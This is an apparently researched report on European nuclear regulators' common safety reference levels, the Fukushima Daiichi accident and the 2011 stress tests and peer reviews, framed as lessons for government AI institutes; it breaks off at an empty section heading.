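# European nuclear regulators' common safety levels and the post-Fukushima stress tests, with lessons for AI institutes

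## Reactor regulators in Europe and the Fukushima accident

National regulators oversee Europe's nuclear power plants. The European Union does not license reactors, and no EU body can close a plant on safety grounds. Since 1999, the heads of the national regulators have met in the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), where they agreed common safety levels for operating reactors and checked one another's national rules against them. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, they also drafted a common reassessment, the "stress test". Seventeen countries applied it to more than 140 reactors, and their experts then reviewed one another's results. Government AI institutes, which test advanced AI systems and mostly have no power to license them, could face a similar task after a serious AI incident. How much of the European procedure they could use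 depends partly on legal powers and technical concepts that reactor regulators already had in 2011.

### Regulators and operators

A nuclear regulator is a public authority with legal power over the companies that run reactors. It grants the licence required to operate a plant, and its inspectors enter the site to examine equipment and records. It can order a company to test, repair or add equipment, and it can stop the reactor if it judges the risk unacceptable. In some countries, a ministry holds part of these powers.

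A Belgian case illustrates regulators' ordinary work. In summer 2012, Electrabel completed a thirty-year inspection of the steel pressure vessel at its Doel 3 reactor and found many flaw indications in the wall. Belgium's regulator, FANC, set up working groups with foreign experts, followed the advice it considered relevant, and drew up specific requirements for the company, as WENRA (2014) recounts in its *Handbook on Reactor Safety*.

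The company (the "operator" or "licensee") nevertheless bears prime responsibility for safety. It runs the plant, employs the people who know the equipment, and pays for repairs. A regulator that designed the repairs would have to judge its own work. WENRA looked for this division of roles abroad, and in 2000 it concluded that Lithuania had to change the legal status of its Ignalina plant so that the operating organisation had full responsibility and authority for safety. The regulator needs money, qualified staff and independence from bodies that promote nuclear power, and WENRA found that Bulgaria's regulator was short of all three.

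### Safety functions and the limits of a design

A reactor is safe as long as its operator can stop the nuclear chain reaction, cool the fuel and contain the radioactive material. A different combination of these functions failed in each of the best-known accidents. At Chernobyl, in 1986, the operators lost control of the reaction, and the plant had no containment vessel. At Three Mile Island in the United States, in 1979, cooling failed but the containment held. At Fukushima the reaction stopped as designed, but then cooling and containment failed. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, is the source of this comparison and the main source for what follows. The fuel still needs cooling after shutdown because radioactive decay keeps heating it, and the systems that remove this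 heat mostly run on electricity or need it for their controls.

No plant can withstand every event, so designers choose a set of events, each with an assumed severity, that the plant must survive. This set is called the design basis. For floods, the designers of Fukushima Daiichi used the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake, which had reached 3.1 m above sea level at a port in the same prefecture. The safety margin is the amount by which conditions can exceed the design basis before a safety function fails. A plant can have a wide margin for one hazard and a narrow one for another. Fukushima Daiichi had a wider margin for earthquakes than for floods. In 2011 the ground under Units 1–5 shook significantly harder than the designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no indication that the shaking had notably damaged safety equipment.

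A cliff-edge effect occurs when a small worsening of conditions causes an abrupt, large worsening of the plant's state. Basements are a typical place for one, since a few centimetres of water above a doorsill can cut a plant's power. Two of Fukushima Daiichi's emergency generators, at Units 2 and 4, needed no cooling water and apparently came through the flood unharmed, but they became useless when water reached their switchgear in a basement. A similar weakness had appeared in 1991, when a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, some of it into the room that housed the emergency power system.

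A station blackout is the loss of both off-site power and the plant's own emergency alternating-current supply. Batteries then keep instruments and some valves working. The Fukushima Daiichi units had enough for eight hours, while plants elsewhere could last between 4 and 72 hours. The ultimate heat sink is the body of water or the air that finally absorbs the fuel's heat. At Fukushima Daiichi this was mainly the Pacific, reached through pumps on the shoreline. Unit 1 also had a condenser that released heat to the atmosphere by boiling water.

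A periodic safety review is a full reassessment of a plant, in which the operator checks it against its licence and newer knowledge. WENRA's members agreed on an interval of at most ten years, according to its page *Reactor Harmonisation Working Group (RHWG)*. Fukushima Daiichi shows what can happen without a thorough review. Japan did not require operators to reassess natural hazards, though the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did so several times voluntarily. In 2009 it calculated a maximum tsunami height of 6.1 m and raised some pump motors. Between 2007 and 2009 it also ran a trial calculation with a different earthquake model, which produced a wave of around 15 m, close to the height of the tsunami that struck in March 2011. That model went beyond the method Japanese experts had agreed on, and both TEPCO and the regulator, NISA, wanted further study. When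 the tsunami struck, the study was still in progress, TEPCO had taken no interim measures against the higher figure, and NISA had not demanded prompt action. Japan had no rule obliging anyone to act on such an estimate while experts were still debating it.

### The accident of 11 March 2011

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake began at 14:46. Three of the plant's six reactors, Units 1–3, were running, and they shut down automatically when sensors detected the motion. The shaking damaged the switchyard and power lines, which cut off the site's outside power, and emergency diesel generators started in all six units. Up to this point the plant had worked as designed.

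The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes later. It was 4–5 m high, and the seawalls, built for 5.5 m, kept it out. A second wave arrived about ten minutes after that, with a run-up (the height it reached on land) of 14–15 m. It wrecked the seawater pumps, which cut the plant off from its heat sink, and flooded the reactor and turbine buildings. Only one of the 13 emergency generators, at Unit 6, kept supplying power, and Units 1–5 were in station blackout.

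Two of the three topics of the European stress test came from these early events in the accident. According to the *Peer review report* (2012) of the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), the EU advisory body that ran the test, the first topic was earthquakes, flooding and extreme weather, and the second was loss of electrical power, loss of the ultimate heat sink, and both together.

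In Units 1, 2 and 4 the water also reached the batteries, their panels or their connections, and direct-current power failed within 10–15 minutes. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or the water level in their reactors, and they had no procedure for a loss of all power. Unit 1 was the first to melt. Just before the wave, its operators had closed a valve on the condenser, in line with procedure, to keep the vessel from cooling too quickly. Afterwards they could not tell which valves were open and could not restart the condenser. Fire engines and a fire pump could inject water only at pressures below 8 bar, and the reactor was still near 70 bar. The IAEA estimates that core damage occurred 4–5 hours after the tsunami and that molten fuel broke through the bottom of the vessel 6–8 hours after it. Water from a fire engine first entered the reactor about 12 hours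 after the tsunami.

Overheated fuel cladding reacts with water and gives off hydrogen. At Unit 1 the hydrogen escaped from the containment into the reactor building and exploded at 15:36 on 12 March. The blast damaged a seawater line and a temporary power supply that workers had connected only minutes earlier and had not yet used.

From then on, problems at one unit worsened conditions at others. Unit 3 had battery power for about two days. Its core began to melt some 43 hours after the tsunami, and on 14 March its building exploded, destroying hoses and fire engines and disabling the venting path that staff had prepared for Unit 2. A steam-driven pump had kept Unit 2's core covered for about 68 hours, although its designers had counted on only four. The core melted after the pump failed. Unit 4 exploded on 15 March, although its reactor held no fuel, because hydrogen from Unit 3 had entered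 the building through a shared ventilation system. Units 5 and 6 avoided meltdown because one generator had survived and their reactors, which had been out of service for some time, produced little heat. The radioactive releases forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

TEPCO had written guidelines for severe accidents, but they did not cover several reactors failing together or a disaster that kept outside help from arriving. The IAEA notes that this matched typical international practice at the time, so European regulators could hardly treat the gap as peculiar to Japan. Severe accident management became the third topic of the stress tests.

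### WENRA, ENSREG, the Commission and the IAEA

Four international bodies with easily confused names appear repeatedly in the European response, and none of them can order an operator to change a plant.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| WENRA | Heads of national nuclear regulators, from inside and outside the EU | Agree common safety levels, which each member undertakes to put into its own country's rules |
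| ENSREG | National regulators of EU states, with or without reactors, and the European Commission | Advise, and organise joint reviews |
| European Commission | The EU's executive | Propose EU law and enforce it against member states; it cannot license or close a reactor |
| IAEA | States from all over the world | Write safety standards and send review missions; each state decides what to do with the advice |

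ENSREG is the youngest of the four. The Commission created it by a 2007 decision as a "High Level Group" on nuclear safety and waste, according to the entry *European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG)* in the yearbook of the Union of International Associations (UIA). WENRA has no founding law. Its strength is that its members can issue requirements to operators in their own countries. Despite its name, its membership also extends beyond Western Europe. *WENRA's Mission*, a page on the association's website, lists 18 members, including the regulators of Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, as well as two associated members and 12 observers.

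The regulators defended this arrangement by arguing that only national authorities have the knowledge to conclude that a plant is safe enough. In a joint paper of July 2003, WENRA argued that nuclear safety cannot be determined from simple numbers or compliance with rules, that every plant then in operation was an individual construction, and that an outsider would have to work at a foreign plant for several years to judge it credibly. The argument has some force, but it also suited the regulators, because the Commission was proposing its own European reviews at the time.

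### Why the regulators founded WENRA

It is also slightly at odds with WENRA's first piece of work, a judgement on other countries' reactors. The heads of ten regulators set up the association in London in February 1999 (date and place from the UIA's entry *Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA)*). WENRA says it was founded because the EU had included nuclear safety in its criteria for admitting new members, and because national safety approaches had developed independently, though all drew on IAEA standards. Germany's environment ministry, the Bundesumweltministerium, mentions only enlargement as the trigger on its page *WENRA*.

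Seven applicant countries had nuclear power: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Western governments were asking their own regulators how safe these plants were, and the regulators decided to pool what they had learnt from working with the applicants. In their first report, in March 1999, they conceded that they knew too little about some plants to form an opinion. For a second version, in October 2000, they met the applicants' regulators and plant operators. They compared each country's regulator and reactors with current Western European practice, in a common format, and recorded where these fell short, but they still made no detailed safety assessment of any plant.

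The regulators judged Hungary's Paks reactors comparable to Western ones of the same age. They found that Units 1–4 at Kozloduy in Bulgaria had "not reached an acceptable level of safety" and that the Ignalina reactors in Lithuania could not realistically reach Western safety levels. At the older Bohunice units in Slovakia, they still doubted whether the confinement system could cope with the failure of a large pipe. A working party of the EU's Council used the regulators' reports to prepare its own, and its recommendations went into the accession negotiations. WENRA records that the acceding countries took adequate measures to meet them.

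The applicants had a strong reason to comply, since they wanted to join the European Union and its members' regulators were judging them. WENRA had no such leverage over its own members when it widened its aims in March 2003 and became a standing network for exchange among Europe's chief regulators.

### Events from 1999 to 2026

- February 1999: the heads of ten regulators founded WENRA.
- 1999: a storm surge flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France.
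- October 2000: WENRA published its full report on the seven applicant countries.
- March 2003: WENRA widened its aims to exchange among its members.
- 2006: WENRA published its first safety reference levels for operating reactors.
- 2007: the Commission created the group now known as ENSREG.
- 11 March 2011: the Fukushima Daiichi accident began.
- 24–25 March 2011: the European Council, the EU's heads of state and government, called for stress tests.
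- 24 May 2011: ENSREG and the Commission agreed on the test's specifications.
- 31 October 2011: operators submitted their final assessments.
- 31 December 2011: regulators submitted their national reports.
- January–April 2012: experts from 24 countries reviewed the reports.
- 2014: WENRA revised its reference levels in the light of Fukushima, and the EU made peer reviews on selected topics a legal duty every six years.
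- 2017: the first of these topical reviews began, on the ageing of plants.
- 2020: WENRA revised the levels again.
- 2025: Petteri Tiippana, head of Finland's regulator, took the chair of WENRA.
- 2026: serious incidents with AI systems confronted government AI institutes with the question of how to reassess a whole industry after a failure.

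## How the regulators wrote and revised common safety levels

In November 1999, nine months after its founding, WENRA set up a working group to find out how its members could bring their rules for existing reactors closer together. The group, later named the Reactor Harmonization Working Group (RHWG), ran a pilot study on six issues between 2000 and 2002. Nine countries took part, though the Netherlands dropped out of the second phase. The main study that followed covered 18 issues in 17 countries. Its January 2006 report contained the first full set of "safety reference levels", short statements of what an operator shall do or what a plant shall have. Each country could compare its own rules with these levels.

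### What counted as harmonization

The group needed a definition it could test. According to WENRA (2003), the report on the pilot study, the group settled on "no substantial differences between countries from the safety point of view", both in generic, formally issued national requirements and in their implementation at the plants. The main study used the same definition.

"Generic" meant that a rule applied equally to every operator in the country, so a legally binding order to a single plant did not qualify. "Formally issued" meant that the rule had a legal basis and appeared in a public document, which excluded anything the operators had written. A regulator's general recommendations counted if it issued them under legal authority. Operators may depart from such a recommendation when they can justify an equally safe alternative, but they risk a sanction if they ignore it.

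A country could fail on its rules, on its plants, or on both. Some regulators had obtained improvements through voluntary agreements with operators, so a plant might have the right equipment even though no rule required it. In the main study, the working group did not accept these agreements as a substitute for rules, because nothing guaranteed that they would survive organisational and economic change (WENRA 2006). This seems right for plants that run for decades, since an operator under financial pressure can drop a voluntary measure, and a new owner may never have agreed to it. The working group conceded, however, that countries relying on agreements did not necessarily have less safe plants. It also counted stricter national rules as harmonized, so no country had a reason to relax its own.

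The regulators left out security and most of radiation protection because WENRA's members have different responsibilities. They avoided technical detail because the members oversee several types of reactor under different legal systems. They also left out regulatory practice, which covers how inspectors enforce a rule and what evidence they accept from an operator. This last omission was awkward because the pilot study had listed equal enforcement among the implications of its own definition, and had warned that two countries could enforce the same requirement differently and end up with different measures at their plants. A comparison against the reference levels therefore covers rules and equipment but shows little about how strict a country's inspectors are.

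### Choosing the issues

Reactor safety is too large a field to compare in full. For the pilot study, the group chose issues that would test its method:

- safety policy
- the operating organisation
- verification and improvement of the design
- management of accidents beyond the design basis
- probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely various accident sequences are
- periodic safety review

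It wanted some issues that looked easy and some that looked hard, and it wanted national rules on them to differ.

In the second study, the regulators' main criterion for choosing issues became whether countries might differ on them in substance. They chose 18 important safety issues, including staff training, ageing and emergency preparedness, and dropped topics on which they expected few significant differences. They drew up the list from the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, IAEA standards, existing national regulations and studies of national practice. They also used a proposal from the industry group behind the European Utility Requirements, a common specification for new reactors, so the industry had some influence before any drafting began.

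Choosing issues in this way saves work, but it can miss a weakness that all countries share. Natural hazards may have been such a weakness. In the January 2006 text, fires inside the plant had their own issue, with 19 levels, while flooding and earthquakes were entries in a list within a single level. WENRA did not claim that the levels covered everything that matters, and the foreword to the revised levels in WENRA (2014) warns against using them to determine a plant's overall safety.

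### National rules or IAEA standards

The working group had to take its levels from somewhere, and the two studies did this differently.

In the pilot study, the group started from the law already in force. It summarised each country's requirements on each issue in a standard table, producing 48 tables for eight countries and six issues. The members then compared the tables and selected the requirements they considered most important for safety. They aimed for what they called the "highest quartile" of existing requirements, though they did not calculate it. A level had to come from among the most advanced rules in Europe but did not have to match the single most advanced one, and the group did not want a compromise between national positions. Where countries could not be ranked in this way, the members relied on their experience as regulators.

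The method produced levels that were hard to dismiss as impossible or untried, because each requirement was already in force in at least one country. That country had probably applied it at its plants, and operators and other interested parties there had most likely had a chance to object to it.

The group compared its levels with the IAEA's standards only afterwards. In a few cases the IAEA text was clearer or covered a further useful point, and the group amended its level. The IAEA's standards were never stricter. On four of the six issues, several of the group's levels were stricter than the IAEA's, particularly on accidents beyond the design basis. There, the group required measures that the IAEA mentioned only as examples of what some states did.

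The main study reversed the pilot's order, starting with the latest IAEA standards and then letting countries propose additions from their own law. WENRA says the process evolved from the pilot and does not argue for the change at length, but some reasons are fairly clear. With 17 countries and 18 issues, the earlier method would have required 306 tables. The pilot had also found that its levels matched the IAEA standards rather well in substance, so the regulators could expect to lose little by starting from an agreed text. There may have been a diplomatic reason too. Seven of the 17 regulators came from countries whose reactors WENRA had judged only a few years earlier, and they could probably accept an international standard more easily than a selection of Western European laws.

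Two of the drafters' choices in the main study gave some protection against the obvious danger that the levels would become weaker. They drew on the IAEA's Safety Guides, which contain recommendations, as well as its Safety Requirements. They also revised the pilot levels instead of discarding them. For example, the pilot's list of equipment for severe accidents, including means to control combustible gases and to keep molten fuel from breaking through the containment, reappeared almost word for word in January 2006.

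Countries could also propose national requirements as additions, which the group called "European deltas". Each requirement had to go further than the IAEA's and already apply by law to existing reactors in the country proposing it. The working group then had to agree that the addition would benefit safety and harmonization. It decided by consensus or majority vote, with one vote for each country, so a single regulator could not block a stricter level.

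The group added very few requirements beyond the IAEA standards. WENRA says this was because IAEA standards were rising and many of its members sat on the committees that wrote them. The pilot study supports this, since it found several IAEA passages whose wording came directly from WENRA countries. Using the Safety Guides must also have reduced the need for additions, because it brought many stricter points into the first drafts. Countries that lacked a proposed rule also had votes, and they may have opposed it because it would create work for them. The published report does not list rejected proposals, so it is hard to tell how much this mattered.

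### From first draft to frozen text

The group appointed a lead country for each issue. That country's regulator picked out the key requirements from the relevant IAEA standards, added key recommendations from the Safety Guides and circulated a draft before the next meeting. At the meeting, the members discussed whether they all understood the wording the same way, whether they could test a country against it, how much detail it needed and what it would contribute to harmonization. Most drafts went through several versions. The group found it difficult to make the levels specific enough without making them too complicated.

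Once the group had endorsed a draft, each country rated its own rules and plants against it, and panels of other regulators questioned the ratings. Where a panel found that countries had interpreted a level differently, the full group agreed on a common understanding, and the lead country amended the wording and "froze" it. Countries then rated themselves again against the frozen version. This took longer than fixing the text first, but it exposed ambiguities while the group could still remove them.

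Some levels became less demanding between the pilot and the final text. The pilot required an operator to communicate its safety policy to subcontractors, but by January 2006 the operator had to communicate only the policy's "key elements". The pilot also required operators to assess their organisational structure at regular intervals, whereas the later level required an assessment when they made changes that might be significant for safety.

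The regulators decided in the pilot study to use the word "shall" in every level. In the IAEA's system, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If the levels had kept this distinction, countries could have treated those with "should" as optional. Because every level used "shall", each country had to test itself against all of them and act on any gap it could not justify. The wording did not make the levels law. WENRA calls them a means of judging national requirements and adds that writing safety standards for the European Union was not its primary goal. A country could even satisfy a "shall" level with a formally issued recommendation of its own.

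### The pledge of December 2005 and the operators' comments

The levels had no legal force, so their effect depended on the regulators' willingness to use them. In Stockholm in December 2005, the heads of WENRA's member authorities signed a policy statement committing them to improve and harmonize their regulatory systems by 2010, with the reference levels as a minimum. They also promised to revise the levels when new knowledge emerged, to seek changes in IAEA standards where appropriate, and to publish their reports and invite comments.

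The statement set a date against which the public could check progress, but it set no penalty for missing that date. Its signatories also could not always do what they had promised on their own, because in some countries binding rules have to come from the government or parliament, and the head of a regulator can only ask for them.

After publication, WENRA received 177 comments on specific levels and 65 more general ones. Most of the technical comments came from the European Nuclear Installations Safety Standards Initiative (ENISS), a consortium of nuclear utilities. WENRA (2013) reports that the regulators revised the levels in response in 2007 and largely rewrote Issue E, on the design basis, and Issue F, on accidents beyond it. A second revision, in January 2008, mainly brought the levels on management systems into line with a new IAEA standard.

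Some levels gave operators more leeway in WENRA (2008) than in the January 2006 text. The 2006 text required operators to provide means to prevent molten fuel from melting through the containment. The 2008 text required them to prevent or mitigate damage by molten fuel "as far as reasonably practicable". The 2006 text also had a separate level listing accidents beyond the design basis, including station blackout and loss of the main heat sink. In 2008, such a list appeared only in an appendix for checking implementation. Other changes did not give operators more leeway. For example, the 2008 text required instrument readings during a severe accident to reach a separate, supplementary control room as well as the main one. WENRA's account does not connect individual comments with individual changes, so the operators' influence on any particular level is uncertain.

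Successive versions of the safety levels grew mainly through the response to Fukushima and later work on hazards. The 2006 version had 291 levels, calculated from the 4,947 ratings that 17 countries gave, with each country rating each level once.

| Version | Levels | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | 291 | First full set, on 18 issues |
| January 2008 | 295 | New text on the design basis and accidents beyond it (from 2007) and on management systems |
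| September 2014 | 342 | Lessons from Fukushima; new issue on natural hazards |
| 2020 (published February 2021) | 362 | Wider coverage of internal and external hazards; leadership; obsolete equipment |

### What the regulators took from Fukushima

In March 2012, WENRA announced working groups on natural hazards, containment in severe accidents and accident management. It then asked the RHWG to review all the levels, but only in light of lessons from the accident. The reviewers used the results of the European stress tests, changes that the IAEA and individual countries were already making, and WENRA's own work on new reactors. They spent most of four meetings between September 2012 and September 2013 on the review, and in November 2013 they published a proposal that would have brought the total to 346 levels. Operators and others had three months to comment. The final text of September 2014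 had 342 levels.

About half of the 18 existing issues, including staff training, maintenance and fire protection, changed little or not at all. Issue F changed most. The 2008 version had 12 levels, mostly on the analysis of selected accidents and protection of the containment, and the 2014 version has 25. It divides accidents more severe than the design basis, now called "design extension conditions", into two categories. In category A, the plant can still prevent severe damage to the fuel. In category B, the operator must assume that such damage has occurred and limit the release of radioactive material. Operators therefore have to prepare for a melted core even if their preventive measures are good.

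Several of the new levels correspond closely to events at Fukushima Daiichi, where problems at one unit spread to others. The 2014 levels require operators to consider all reactors and spent fuel stores on a site together, including how one can affect another. If units share staff or equipment, the operator must show that each unit will have enough at all times. Batteries must last until workers can recharge them or bring in another source of power. If an emergency plan relies on mobile pumps or generators, the plant needs permanent connection points that workers can reach under accident conditions. The site must also have enough supplies of its own to last until the operator can confidently expect outside help.

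The regulators also gave much more attention to spent fuel pools, which hold fuel that has been removed from the reactor but still needs cooling. The 2008 levels defined the cooling function as removing heat from the core, and since 2014 the definition has also covered spent fuel. When WENRA published the revision, its members had 136 power reactors in 17 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima*.

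Issue T, on natural hazards, was new. The 2008 levels required a plant's designers to take account of "extreme" rainfall, snow and site flooding, and a footnote tied the word "extreme" to historical weather data for the region. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi had relied on similar evidence. Issue T sets a target frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, or one event in 10,000 years on average, for selecting the events a plant must withstand. Written records rarely go back more than a few centuries, so engineers have to combine them with geological evidence and statistical models. For earthquakes, the design must also allow for a peak ground acceleration of at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity, even where the calculated hazard is lower.

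One level in the new issue requires operators to identify all natural hazards that might affect a site, including related ones. WENRA (2015), the guidance on Issue T, gives the example of an earthquake and a tsunami. Operators must then devise protection, preferably with passive features that need no power or human action. They must also examine events more severe than the design basis to make sure that no cliff edge lies close to it.

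WENRA wrote separate guidance for regulators, as reviewers of the stress tests had recommended. Its *Guidance on External Flooding* (2016) covers the process from identifying flood hazards to considering floods beyond the design basis. Such documents add no requirements, as WENRA's *Guidance on Extreme Weather Conditions* (2020) states explicitly. Separate guidance let the regulators explain difficult calculations at length while keeping the safety levels short enough to check.

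The revision also addressed delays like TEPCO's in acting on its higher tsunami estimate. The 2008 European levels already required a review of the design basis when significant new safety information appeared. A level added in 2014 goes further and requires operators to analyse any new information within a time that reflects its importance for safety, and to make reasonably practicable improvements promptly. Three levels on safety culture require managers, among other things, to discourage complacency and encourage staff to challenge unsafe conditions. These levels are much harder to check than the height of a flood wall because an inspector has to judge behaviour.

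In the next version, WENRA (2021), the regulators completed this work by taking up issues they had not revised after Fukushima, such as ageing. For ageing, they used results from the EU's first topical peer review. They also extended the issue on fires to cover all hazards inside a plant, and the issue on natural hazards to cover all hazards outside it. The guidance on external hazards, WENRA (2020), accordingly lists human-induced hazards as well as natural ones.

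### A level on heat removal, from 2008 to 2020

The revisions changed what plants had to provide for heat removal. In 2008, level E9.7 required a means of removing heat from the core after shutdown, including during accidents within the design basis. Designers had to assume that the plant had lost outside power and that one further component had failed. For the more severe loss of the ultimate heat sink, operators had to analyse the event and look for reasonably practicable measures. Neither Issue E nor Issue F required a second, independent way of cooling the fuel that would work after a flood higher than the plant was designed for.

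At Fukushima Daiichi, a single wave disabled the seawater pumps and nearly all the emergency generators, far more than the one further failure assumed in E9.7. A plant could therefore have met E9.7 and still been defenceless against such a wave.

In 2014, the regulators extended the old level, now numbered E9.9, to spent fuel. They also added F4.7, a level for more severe events, which requires "sufficient independent and diverse means including necessary power supplies" to remove heat from the core and the spent fuel. At least one of these means must still work after an external hazard more severe than the design basis. "Independent" means that the failure of one does not disable the others, and "diverse" means that they work in different ways. Two sets of pumps on the same shoreline would be unlikely to qualify, because the same flood could destroy both.

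The condenser at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1 needed no seawater pumps, but its operators could not restart it without power. Because F4.7 refers to power supplies, it would require the operator to protect the power for such a system as well as the system itself. Mobile equipment may be part of the solution if the operator shows that it has enough capacity and the operator allows for the time needed to bring it into use.

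The regulators left F4.7 unchanged in 2020. The level still does not specify how many means are "sufficient" or how much more severe than the design basis the flood or earthquake must be, so each national regulator has to decide both.

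## How national rules were checked against the levels

WENRA's safety levels affect a reactor only once a national regulator applies them and an operator acts on them, so WENRA's members checked one another's rules in two rounds. The first round involved 17 countries and ended with the report of January 2006. The second, in 2016, covered the levels that the regulators had added or revised after Fukushima. In both rounds, each country rated itself, and regulators from other countries then questioned the ratings.

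### Self-assessment and panels

In the first round, each regulator filled in a table for each of the 18 issues. For every level, it stated whether the country had an equivalent national requirement and whether all operating plants had put the level into practice. It gave each answer a letter:

- A: adopted. The national rule, or the practice at the plants, matched the level in substance.
- B: a difference existed, but the country could justify it on safety grounds and did not have to change anything.
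- C: a difference existed, and the country should remove it.

A country could therefore record a C for rules and an A for plants on the same level.

A national requirement counted only if it was public, so Belgium lost most of the credit it could have received. Each Belgian plant's licence required the operator to follow the plant's safety analysis report, which made the report legally binding, but the report was not public. WENRA (2011) records that Belgian regulation formally covered only a few issues in 2006. For the second round, WENRA also accepted licence conditions if they were public and appeared in the licence of every plant in the country.

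The working group agreed that a country could claim a B if other national rules covered the level well enough, if the regulator had accepted a technical reason for an exemption, or if an old plant was already due to close. A country could also claim a B for a new rule or plant modification that it expected to finish by the end of 2005. That was generous, since an unfinished rule binds no one. In the second round, by contrast, Slovenia rated many levels C even though it had already written them into draft rules, according to WENRA's *Peer Review of the Implementation of the 2014 Safety Reference Levels* (2018). A C could mean anything from one missing keyword to no rule at all, so countries with the same number of Cs could have very different amounts of work ahead.

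The 17 countries questioned each other's ratings in two groups, of nine and eight, whose membership changed between meetings. WENRA called this panel benchmarking. Countries sent out their self-assessments beforehand, ideally two weeks ahead. At the meeting, each country showed its table and explained its ratings, and the others asked for evidence. If a panel remained divided, it voted. A country that could not convince the panel had to find more evidence or change its rating, and it was given a C in the meantime. After a plenary meeting had settled disputed wording, each country corrected its ratings and based its national action plan on the remaining Cs.

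This procedure put the burden of proof on the country that claimed to have adopted a level. The panels also became stricter over the 18 months of meetings. At first they accepted national rules that resembled a level in substance, but WENRA found it hard to judge this consistently, so the panels began to look for the level's keywords in the national text. Every country then revised its earlier ratings under the stricter test. Regulators can apply a keyword test more consistently, but a country can pass it by copying the wording, even if its inspectors interpret the words differently from those in neighbouring countries.

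### The results of January 2006

Across all countries and levels, the first round's ratings were as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | 2,703 (55%) | 195 (4%) | 2,049 (41%) |
| Practice at plants | 4,349 (88%) | 291 (6%) | 307 (6%) |

Plants met many more of the levels than national rules required. Only about 30% of the ratings for rules on safety policy were As, but plants in every country had put nearly all of the safety policy levels into practice. Only two countries formally required long-term staffing plans. Emergency preparedness had the best rules, with 80% rated A, and only one of its plant ratings was a C. WENRA suggested that operators had followed plant-specific orders and informal agreements, or had acted on their own initiative.

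The gap between 55% for rules and 88% for plants may overstate the difference. The keyword test lowered the figure for rules, while the figure for plants came mostly from what regulators already knew through inspections and safety documents. Panels asked for references to plant documents but could not check plant practice as rigorously as a published rule.

### The deadline of 2010

WENRA reported how far countries had progressed by September 2010 towards that year's deadline for harmonization. It published a statement from each country rather than a European percentage, because the revisions of 2007 and 2008 had changed the levels too much for a comparison with the percentages of 2006.

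Only the United Kingdom declared the work on its rules complete. Sweden acknowledged that it would miss the deadline. In 2007 it had counted 46 gaps in its rules, and it planned to close 34 in 2011 and the other 12 in a revision expected in 2012. It attributed the delay mostly to a merger of two authorities and to legal changes. Bulgaria lacked two guides, and Switzerland had covered about 80% of the levels. Germany was still testing a draft with five of its federal states, and France's new regulations depended on an order that the government had not yet signed.

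There was less left to do at the plants, but some of the work was slow. German operators had dealt with all but two of their 28 Cs. Hungary had resolved 13 of 37 and did not expect to finish its guidelines for severe accidents at the last reactor until the end of 2014. Belgium planned to finish its most laborious work, on risk analysis and fire protection, in 2015. Lithuania had closed its Ignalina plant and dropped the levels that the operator had not yet put into practice.

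Most countries missed the deadline, but it led to a good deal of new law. Belgium's regulation dealt mainly with radiation protection, so its regulator used the structure of the levels to draft a new regulation on nuclear safety. Part of the new regulation also applied to research reactors and fuel facilities. Some operators modified their plants before the new rules arrived. The working group found that the project had taken far more staff and time than it had expected. The working group's report appeared in January 2011, two months before the Fukushima accident.

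### The second round

In October 2014, WENRA's members committed to adopting the revised levels, with a target date of 2017. Of the 342 levels, 101 were new or revised. The working group checked only these, since it had reviewed the others in 2010. It left practice at the plants for a separate exercise. Each country rated its rules as they stood on 31 October 2015. It had to explain briefly how it met each level rated A and justify each B rating. Levels rated C needed no explanation, but the country had to include them in its plan.

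Other regulators then read the self-assessments and sent written questions. Most countries answered in writing before the meetings, which left more time for unresolved points. The group divided the work among three meetings in 2016:

- January: 19 levels, a deliberately small batch to gain experience with the method
- May: 38 levels on the design basis and more severe accidents
- autumn: 44 levels on accident procedures, emergency preparedness and natural hazards

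At each meeting, three groups of five or six countries worked in parallel. Each country had an hour, though many needed longer. Plenary sessions settled disputes and made the groups' findings consistent.

Every country was supposed to review at least the others in its own group, but WENRA lists no written reviews by Romania or Czechia. Germany reviewed almost every other country in all three batches. Its reviews must have helped keep the standard similar across the three groups, but they also made the result depend heavily on one regulator.

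WENRA describes the task as checking 101 levels in each of 18 countries, but its tables cover only 16. The missing two appear to be Italy and Lithuania, neither of which had a reactor in operation. Both were among the 17 members that World Nuclear News listed in 2014. Ukraine, then an observer, also took part in the review, which brings the total to 18.

The table shows how many of the 101 levels each country claimed to have adopted, counting both A and B, and how many remained after the review.

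| Country | Claimed | After review | Written questions received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 97 | 95 | 198 |
| Finland | 99 | 90 | 183 |
| Hungary | 85 | 81 | 85 |
| Germany | 91 | 80 | 121 |
| Netherlands | 76 | 75 | 106 |
| Switzerland | 81 | 66 | 118 |
| Slovakia | 67 | 57 | 64 |
| Sweden | 71 | 56 | 103 |
| Romania | 44 | 43 | 37 |
| France | 40 | 41 | 105 |
| Belgium | 44 | 40 | 105 |
| Slovenia | 29 | 27 | 81 |
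| Ukraine | 30 | 27 | 49 |
| Czechia | 45 | 16 | 140 |
| Bulgaria | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 101 | not rated | not given |

The review reduced the 15 rated countries' total claims from 900 to 795, a net drop of 12%. WENRA calls the reductions generally insignificant. That is fair for most countries, but Czechia lost 29 of its 45 claims, and Sweden and Switzerland lost 15 each. Self-assessment alone would have been misleading about at least these three.

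The figures also went out of date quickly. Bulgaria had adopted one level by the date of the snapshot, but it had been drafting new regulations since 2014. The main regulation, which took almost all the revised levels into account, came into force in October 2016, while the review was still under way.

### How to read a level's score

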